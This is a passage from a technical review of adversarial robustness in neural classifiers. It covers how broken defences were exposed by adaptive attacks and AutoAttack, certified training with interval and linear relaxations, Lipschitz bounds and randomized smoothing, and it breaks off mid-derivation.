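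| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

The defence's 30% accuracy was lower than the 47% from PGD training without the encoding. The designers had trained against an attack that worked poorly on thermometer encoding, so they never trained the network on the perturbations that later fooled it. Their own results hinted that the attack was weak, because perturbations computed on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network had cut it only to 80%.

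Defense-GAN, which redraws handwritten digits using a generative network, was only partly broken. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could itself produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged and so have 0% accuracy. The real version redraws them imprecisely, which spoils the attack, and a second attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of the defence's remaining protection therefore seems to have come from its imprecise redrawing.

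The two defences that held up were PGD training and the related cascade adversarial training, which adds perturbed images from an earlier network to the training data. Attacks on the PGD-trained network succeeded on many images, but not on enough to contradict its designers' claims. The designers had already run the checks that would have exposed obfuscated gradients. Cascade training's designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 4 levels. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, whereas PGD training gets over 70% at that limit.

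### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a search is failing:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

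These are reasonable warning signs, because a working search should produce none of them. For example, an attacker with no limit should always succeed, because it can replace a cat with a lorry. But other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence was genuine, even though a defence can show none of them and still fail.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training to train a standard network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At a limit of 4 levels, accuracy under PGD was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged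 its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

The noise probably blurred the gradient without pointing it in a completely wrong direction. Iterative attacks could therefore still beat one-step attacks, and larger perturbation limits could still help, even though every attack was weaker than it should have been. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of checks might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the list, but say this may still leave gaps.

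### Fitting the attack to the defence

The alternative to a checklist is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives guidelines for such testing and remarks that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

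"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. The defences failed for many different reasons.

One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, on the theory that a single perturbation would rarely fool them all. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% with a perturbation limit of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels). The attacks used to test it had stopped too early, although nothing in the design obviously damages gradients. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points brought it to 7%, and a different type of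 attack, repeated a few times, brought it to 0%.

Another defence combined many networks through an error-correcting code. It computed logarithms and exponentials in an order that made gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and making a few standard improvements to the attack's search reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. The original paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel value could move by half its full range, which should have revealed that the evaluation was flawed. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier must give them all the same answer. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy then can't exceed 10%.

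A third defence tried to detect adversarial images by comparing the network's outputs with and without added noise, and its reported detection rate was 71.4%. PGD succeeded in finding images with high loss, but this was the wrong objective, because the network misclassified those images with abnormal confidence and the detector picked up on this. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that made the outputs resemble those for an ordinary image of another class. After they also averaged over the noise, their images always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them.

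*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen defences using only known techniques, and concludes that the problem was how people ran their evaluations. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so the paper argues that adaptive testing can't be automated.

### Standard tests

Even so, a standard test can catch many mistakes cheaply. One of the commonest comes from the loss function that PGD usually maximises, the cross-entropy. A network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. With two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's score minus the other one. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Multiplying every score by a constant $\alpha>0$ changes none of the network's answers, but the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ becomes

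$$-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{\alpha m}}.$$

For $m=2$, this slope has size 0.12 when $\alpha=1$ and about $10^{-85}$ when $\alpha=100$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny slope would be enough in exact arithmetic. But single-precision arithmetic rounds $10^{-85}$ to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced this loss with a ratio. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, it is

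$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all scores by $\alpha$ now changes nothing, because $\alpha$ cancels. The ratio is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

The AutoAttack suite runs two versions of PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a variant of the difference-of-logits ratio that aims at particular wrong classes. Both start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, so the tester doesn't have to choose a step size. The suite also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

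Four of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, at limits of about 8 levels, show why one attack is not enough:

| Network | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Network with very large scores | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
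| Network trained with an unusual loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| "k-winners" network | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

AutoAttack (in one case a version needing slightly more computation) gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. For the remaining model, the results differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, which is compatible with the case for adaptive attacks.

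Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* around AutoAttack. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclusions closely match the three sources of obfuscated gradients. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but know of no standard test that works reliably on the excluded models. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that designers can't succeed merely by beating AutoAttack.

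The k-winners network shows that this precaution is needed. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which outputs are kept and make the loss jump. AutoAttack had already lowered the network's accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack had been much more effective than the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the five warning signs, so Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network of the same design by averaging gradients over many nearby points, and cut its accuracy from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

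Later work has tried to improve on the hand-picked suite. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), a program chooses the combination of attacks. AutoAttack is still used, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which measures robustness as part of a study of privacy.

### Overconfident text classifiers

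Attacks on text usually try word or character changes and keep those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. They often need no gradients, but they do need that confidence to vary. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that extreme confidence can block these attacks too.

A classifier turns its scores $l_1,\dots,l_C$ into probabilities by

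$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering $T$ has the same effect as multiplying the scores by $\alpha$ above. The model becomes almost certain of every answer without changing any of them. Raina and colleagues did this to a classifier of film reviews that was 88.96% accurate on unaltered text. Its accuracy under TextFooler, a standard word-substitution attack, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. They then ran the attack on a copy with the temperature reset to give sensible probabilities, and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident model. Accuracy was 17.82% again.

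No one would deploy this trick as a serious defence, but training can produce the same effect unintentionally. Raina and colleagues traced one case to a step that rescales the gradients used to update the network. Adding this step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%, but it dropped to 18.79% after recalibration. Recalibration also reduced the accuracy of an adversarial training method that included the step, from 56.54% to 18.36%.

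Training at a temperature of 200 produced a smaller gain that survived recalibration. It forces the network's scores further apart, and it raised the 18.79% to 26.83% while lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point.

### What better tests leave behind

Most of these failures are evidence about how the defences were evaluated. They refute the claim that a particular model was robust, and in many cases the defence had added no robustness. They don't show that a robust model is impossible. Nor do they show that every idea behind the failed defences is useless, a conclusion Tramèr and colleagues explicitly decline to draw.

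Bad evaluation also makes the training problem harder. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding or k-winners left networks less robust than PGD training alone, because the defence disabled the search for adversarial examples and the network learned very little from the examples it found. Designers who trust that same search to measure robustness will then think the combination is an improvement.

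Poor evaluation can't explain why the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network gets more than half the test images wrong under attack. Several years of stronger attacks lowered its reported accuracy by only about 3 points, so the original evaluation was fairly good.

The robust accuracy of one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison is known almost exactly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, and the network's designers trained it so that they could also prove a lower bound, which is 93.32%. A new attack could therefore cause errors on at most 64 more of the 10,000 test digits.

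## What does it take to prove robustness over the whole set?

A proof has to cover every member of $U(x)$, including those that no search would find. The exact worst-case loss would show whether the model is robust, but computing it is NP-complete. Researchers therefore compute a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is easier. If the bound is low enough to rule out a misclassification, the model is right on the whole set, even if the worst perturbation is unknown.

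Certified training puts such an upper bound $\bar L$ into the training objective in place of the unknown maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\bar L(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad \bar L(\theta,x,y)\ \ge\ \max_{z\in U(x)}L(\theta,z,y).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues explain why it is safer to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss than the loss found by an attack. An attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so training can lower the loss it finds simply by making the attack fail, as happened with single-step training. A loose upper bound overestimates the worst-case loss, so training tends to avoid parameters where the bound is loose.

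The drawback is that the objective also penalises networks that are robust but hard to prove robust. How much this matters depends on the bound.

### Passing intervals through the network

The cheapest bound is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every unit in the network a lower and an upper limit, and works forward from the limits on the pixels. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. For the pixels these are $x$ and $\epsilon$. An affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$, turns them into

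$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The new interval runs from $\mu'-r'$ to $\mu'+r'$. To pass it through a ReLU, one applies the ReLU to both ends, because a ReLU never decreases as its input rises.

In the first layer, the half-width for a unit is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This is the same as the worst-case shift of a linear classifier, so the interval is exact for each unit taken alone. The bounds become loose in later layers because IBP does not account for the units sharing the same pixels. Two neighbouring units may each reach their upper limits under different pixel changes, even though no single image brings both to their limits.

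At the output, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class's score is higher in every comparison, the method certifies the image. Gowal and colleagues tighten this step by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the scores are $3h$ and $2h$ for some unit $h$ between 0 and 1. Separate intervals of $[0,3]$ and $[0,2]$ would allow a difference from −2 to 3, but the actual difference is $h$, which can't be negative.

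The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Wong and Kolter use a tighter bound that remembers how units depend on one another. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If both limits are positive or both negative, the ReLU is linear over that range and causes no difficulty. Otherwise the unit is called unstable, and its output $a=\max(0,z)$ follows a bent line. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

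$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Every constraint is now linear, so finding the worst case is a linear program, which can be solved exactly and efficiently. For each wrong class, the program minimises the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. If every minimum is positive, no member of the perturbation set can change the answer. If any minimum is negative, the result is inconclusive, because that minimum may come from a combination of outputs inside the triangles that no real image produces.

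Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class at every training step would still take far too long. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using duality. Each minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. They can therefore pick a reasonable solution instead of the best one and still have a proof. They showed that the dual has nearly the same structure as the gradient calculation in ordinary training, so a single backward pass gives the bound. The solution they chose replaces the triangle's two lower edges with one line parallel to the upper edge.

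The method also needs the limits $l$ and $u$ for every unit, which it computes layer by layer in the same way. This step takes the most computation because it requires a separate pass for each pixel value and each unstable unit. Training a small convolutional network for MNIST took about 5 hours on one graphics processor and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### How looseness builds up with depth

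A small network shows the difference between the two bounds. Let $z$ lie in $[-2,2]$, and let two units each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The network subtracts one unit's output from the other's, so its output is always 0.

IBP gives each unit the interval $[0,2]$ but does not track that they are copies, so its bound on their difference is $[-2,2]$, as if one could be 0 while the other is 2.

The linear program keeps the constraint that both units receive the same input $z$. For a given $z$, it allows each unit's output to lie anywhere from $\max(0,z)$ to $(z+2)/2$. This range is widest at $z=0$, where one unit can be at 0 and the other at 1. The resulting bound on the network's output is $[-1,1]$, which is half as wide but still loose, because the true output is constant.

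Real layers add up many units, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that eight units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and that the next layer adds four of them and subtracts the other four. The result is still 0. If $z$ has the range $[-r,r]$, IBP gives the result a range of $[-4r,4r]$ and the triangle relaxation gives it $[-2r,2r]$. Now feed this result into another block of the same kind, and so on:

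| Blocks | True output | IBP | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8 to 8 | −4 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −32 to 32 | −8 to 8 |
| 5 | 0 | −2,048 to 2,048 | −64 to 64 |

Each block takes in the previous block's slack as if it were real variation in the input, then adds slack of its own. Both bounds grow exponentially with depth, though at different rates. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the same causes of looseness in ordinary networks: the relaxation loses a little at every unstable unit, it ignores dependencies between units in the same layer, and loose limits in early layers loosen the limits in later ones.

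### A bound for the whole layer at once

Raghunathan and colleagues took a different approach, which applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Let $g(z)$ be the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct one, so that an attack succeeds when $g$ becomes positive. The gradient at $x$ alone, which the fast gradient sign method uses, can give far too low an estimate of the attacker's best result. Using the largest gradient anywhere in the ball gives a true upper bound:

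$$g(z)\ \le\ g(x)+\epsilon\max_{z'\in U(x)}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial g(z')}{\partial z'_i}\right|.$$

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient depends on $z'$ only through which units are on. Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker choose any on-off pattern, including patterns that no image in the ball would produce. Even this simplified problem resembles maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so as to cut as many connections as possible. A well-known approximation replaces each two-valued variable with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two variables with the inner product of their vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently, and its maximum is never below the true one.

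The bound from the semidefinite program depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation per pair of classes covers every image. Any feasible solution to the program's dual also gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues could train the dual variables together with the network and get a guarantee at any point during training. Solving the semidefinite programs took about 8 hours for a network that had not been trained this way.

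### A proof depends on how the network was trained

Experiments on MNIST in 2018 showed that these bounds could be useful, but only on networks trained to suit them. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the semidefinite method produced a network with 4.2% error on unaltered digits and a proven limit of 35% error under any attack. Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had 1.80% error on unaltered digits and 4.11% under PGD, with a proven limit of 5.82%. When they applied the same bound to an ordinary network, the limit was 100%.

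That ordinary network really was fragile, since PGD raised its error to 81.68%. A better test of the proofs is a network that is fairly robust but was trained on a different bound. Wong and Kolter supplied Raghunathan and colleagues with a network of the same two-layer design as theirs, trained on the linear-programming bound. The two methods gave these limits on error:

| Two-layer MNIST network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
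|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network withstands most PGD attacks, yet one method gives a useful proof of its robustness and the other gives an almost worthless one. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that its weights don't suit the proof method.

Gowal and colleagues took this further by training with IBP. Even a crude bound may be good enough if training can shape the network to suit it, though IBP is so loose on ordinary networks that most researchers had assumed they would need tighter bounds that take more computation. Gowal and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss computed from IBP's worst-case scores. They began with only the ordinary loss and $\epsilon=0$, then gradually raised the weight of the worst-case loss to one half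 and $\epsilon$ to its full size. Training didn't work properly without the gradual increase in $\epsilon$.

The networks did adapt. Gowal and colleagues compared the limits on error from IBP with those from a much more precise solver:

| Perturbation limit | IBP | Precise solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 55.88% | 49.98% |
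| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The previous best limits had been 3.67% for MNIST at 0.1, 19.32% at 0.3, and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. IBP training was also much faster than an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 2 minutes with the improved method. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds and PGD training took 8.5.

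Adapting to the bound can greatly reduce accuracy, however. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a perturbation limit of just 1 level. Its error on unaltered images was 84.04%, compared with 51.52% for a PGD-trained network of the same design and 48.84% for an ordinary one. They proved that its error under attack could not exceed 93.87%. This was the first guarantee of its kind for ImageNet that beat guessing among the 1,000 classes, but it covers only about 6% of the images.

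### The convex relaxation barrier

Could a better relaxation give good guarantees for networks that haven't adapted to it? Salman and colleagues studied the limits of methods that relax the network one layer at a time, a large family that includes IBP, Wong and Kolter's bound and most others of the time. For ReLUs, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than using the full triangle at every unit and solving every linear program exactly. They proved that methods that use the dual problem have the same limit, even if they take the dual of the original network without relaxing it first.

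They then computed the limit itself on small networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time over 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran PGD and an exact solver with a time limit of one hour. The table gives error rates on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, with a range where the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | PGD | Exact solver | Best layer-wise bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
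|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, 500 hidden units | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| PGD-trained, 200 hidden units | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, 200 hidden units | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the PGD-trained networks, the best possible layer-wise bound is only 7 to 10 percentage points better than Wong and Kolter's fast approximation, and still about 30 points above what the exact solver could prove. Better layer-wise algorithms would therefore not have helped much. The barrier limits what can be proved about a given network, and is little evidence about which networks training can produce. Salman and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the success of IBP training as an example.

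The last row also gives evidence about PGD's accuracy, because the exact solver finished there. PGD missed harmful perturbations for about one digit in a hundred. On networks of the same size trained and tested with larger perturbations, it missed up to 2.6 in a hundred. These misses are small compared with the 30-point gap in the other rows, so on small networks the proven bounds seem to be much further from the true robust accuracy than the attack results are.

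### Splitting the problem into cases

The standard way past the barrier is to combine a relaxation with a search over cases, known as branch and bound. For one image and one wrong class, it works like this:

1. Compute a relaxed bound over the whole perturbation set. If the correct class wins, stop, because the image is safe.
2. Check whether the worst point in the relaxation corresponds to a real image that fools the network. If it does, stop, because the image is not safe.
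3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and split the problem in two, one case where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The unit is linear in each case, so its triangle shrinks to a line.
4. Compute a new bound for each case, discard the cases that are now proven safe, and keep splitting the rest.

In the network with two copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a single split at $z=0$ lets the linear program prove that the two units' outputs never differ. Both output 0 when $z\le0$, and both output $z$ when $z\ge0$. After the same split, IBP still allows a difference between −2 and 2 when $z$ runs from 0 to 2. Getting a narrow bound from IBP would require cutting the range of $z$ into many small pieces.

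The search always finishes in principle because a network has finitely many units to split, but $n$ unstable units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. The running time depends on how many cases the bound can discard early, and so depends much more on how the network was trained than on its size. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact method, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for a network with 300 units. Their own comparison used a newer exact solver by Vincent Tjeng and colleagues, which often failed to finish within an hour on PGD-trained networks of 200 to 500 units.

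Networks trained with certified methods are far easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues used a commercial solver, limited to 10 minutes per image, on networks with between roughly 8,000 and 230,000 hidden units. When the solver timed out, they used a linear program instead, and they counted an image as vulnerable if that failed too. For their smallest network, trained on MNIST with Wong and colleagues' method, only 58 of 10,000 digits remained unresolved at $\epsilon=0.3$ and 3 at $\epsilon=0.1$. Their ImageNet network had 1.8 million hidden units, too many for the exact solver, so its guarantee comes from IBP alone.

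Networks can also be trained to be quick to verify. Gowal and colleagues describe a method by Kai Xiao and colleagues that penalises unstable units during training, so the solver has fewer cases to check. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, it gave a proven upper limit on error of 4.40%, compared with 2.23% for IBP training.

An exact search can also find failures that attacks miss. In one example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten 8 at $\epsilon=0.1$. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

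### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If looseness is the problem, training on a tighter bound should help. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) contains a simple theorem to this effect. A strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as a loose one with the same parameters, including the parameters that are best for the loose one. With a perfect optimiser, training on the tighter relaxation would therefore certify at least as many images as training on the loose one.

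In experiments, however, training with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than IBP, gives lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports the same for DeepPoly, which is much more precise than IBP but also gives lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The usual explanation is that tight relaxations produce objectives that are hard to optimize with gradient descent. DeepPoly, for example, bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a single line, either $a\ge0$ or $a\ge z$, whichever leaves less area between the line and the upper bound. With $l=-1$, it chooses $a\ge0$ when $u$ is below 1 and $a\ge z$ when $u$ is above 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore lower the smallest output that the relaxation allows from 0 to −1. This makes the training objective jump, and the gradient does not reflect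 the jump. IBP's bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights. Tight relaxations also tend to make the objective more sensitive to small changes in the parameters, which probably means more local minima where training can get stuck.

This explanation fits the theorem, which assumes that the optimiser is perfect, which real optimisers are not. It also explains why researchers have improved certified training in two seemingly opposite ways. One is to keep the tight relaxation and smooth the objective, as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* does by averaging the loss over random changes to the network's parameters. The other is to keep IBP but use intervals that are deliberately too narrow, for example by propagating a box smaller than the perturbation set. This tends to sacrifice less accuracy, but the computed loss is no longer a true upper bound, so a sound verifier has to check the network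 after training.

Many of the best recent methods use narrowed intervals. This partly abandons the original argument for certified training, that an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safe to minimise because it can't underestimate that loss. In practice, a compromise between a lower and an upper bound trains better networks than either bound alone, provided that someone can verify the result.

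### What intervals can never prove

Much certified training relies on IBP, so it matters whether networks exist that IBP can certify. Earlier theorems established a version of the universal approximation theorem for networks that interval analysis can handle, so suitable networks exist for a wide range of tasks.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two negative results about interval analysis. One concerns three points on a line with alternating labels, each surrounded by a region that touches its neighbours' regions. A network with one hidden layer can classify all three regions correctly. But for any ReLU network, of any depth or shape, one of the regions contains an interval that interval analysis can't prove the network classifies correctly.

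The other result concerns networks with one hidden layer, and it holds even if there are gaps between the regions. Put points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to be correct within a distance $\alpha$ of each. Interval analysis can't prove this for any network with one hidden layer once there are

$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\alpha}\right\rceil+5$$

points or more. For $\alpha=1/2$, nine points are enough.

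This happens because the function's output has to go up and down between the points, and each turn needs at least one more ReLU to change the slope. A ReLU that switches on at one point stays on for all points further along in the same direction. The slopes of these active units mostly cancel in the network's actual output, but IBP adds their absolute values. The interval therefore widens with the number of turns, until it includes outputs of both signs at one end of the line or the other.

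Mirman and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for the poor certified accuracy of real networks. This is plausible for shallow networks but less convincing for deep ones. The general theorem requires regions that come arbitrarily close together, whereas perturbations of 8 levels leave wide gaps between the regions around most photographs of different things. With such gaps, the earlier existence theorems apply to deeper networks, but they don't establish whether training can find these networks or how large they would have to be.

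### Certified accuracy on photographs

Gowal and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 32.04% at a limit of 8 levels. It had a lower error under PGD than PGD-trained networks of the same size, but a higher error on unaltered images. Larger PGD-trained networks at the time were about 47% accurate under attack. Mirman and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy in 2021 at the easier limit of 2 levels was 60.5%. The best ordinary networks then classified over 95% of unaltered images correctly.

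The leading methods at 8 levels no longer propagate bounds through an ordinary ReLU network. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best results in that setting come from Lipschitz-based methods, which build a limit on sensitivity into the network's design. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the distance between two inputs. Suppose that every class score has constant $K$, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel value. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can then lower the correct score by at most $K\epsilon$ and raise another by at most $K\epsilon$, so the image is safe whenever

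$$s_y(x)-\max_{i\ne y}s_i(x)\ >\ 2K\epsilon,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of class $i$. One ordinary pass through the network is enough to check this.

The idea is old, but it works badly on ordinary networks. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network, but this assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can and passes it on in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Wong and Kolter remark that such layer-by-layer bounds are typically worse than theirs by many orders of magnitude. If the designer restricts each layer to a constant of at most 1, however, the product is also at most 1, no matter how deep the network is. As with IBP, a crude bound becomes useful once the network is designed or trained to suit it. However, the restriction rules out many functions that an ordinary network could represent.

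Certified training can benefit from more data as well. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, reports that training on artificially generated images has raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8 percentage points. These gains don't automatically carry over to other perturbation sets, because a Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance. On CIFAR-10, changing each of an image's 3,072 values by $\epsilon$ moves it a Euclidean distance of about $55\epsilon$, so a network designed for small Euclidean changes may have a very weak guarantee for the l-infinity ball.

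A recent approach for ReLU networks is distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The teacher has good attack accuracy but no useful certificate, so the student also trains on a certified objective. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports gains comparable to those of the best earlier improvements, though the method takes noticeably more computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach and, like other recent work, uses seven-layer convolutional networks. Its perturbation limit for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is 1 level.

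The model with the highest attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, about 74%, has no certificate. Nobody knows how much of that accuracy would remain under an exact search, because none of the methods above can give a useful guarantee for a network of that size trained only against attacks.

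## Can random noise and voting give cheaper guarantees?

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, unlike relaxations and Lipschitz limits, which depend on its internals. It makes many noisy copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is lopsided enough, one can prove that no small change to the input would change the winning class.

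Researchers first used this kind of voting as a defence without proof. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved a guarantee, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise when only the network's votes are known.

### From a vote to a radius

The guarantee is for a Euclidean ball, in which the squares of all the changes to an image may add up to at most $R^2$. It works like this:

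1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and train an ordinary network on noisy images with their usual labels.
2. To certify an image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classify 100 such copies, and note the most common class.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class. (Using the same copies to pick the class and to measure its support would bias the estimate upwards.)
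4. Turn the count into a lower limit $p$ on the true probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to this class. The limit may be wrong at most once in 1,000 times.
5. If $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve to its left. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose $\sigma=0.25$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same class. Then $p$ is about 0.989, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.29, and the radius is 0.57. Within that radius, an attacker could change one value by 146 of its 256 levels, or 1,000 values by between 4 and 5 levels each.

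To see where the formula comes from, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$, but the old and new clouds still overlap a lot, so most of the votes can't change. The question is how many votes the winning class could lose in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues show that among all classifiers that give the class a share $p$ of the original cloud, the worst one divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the share after the move is

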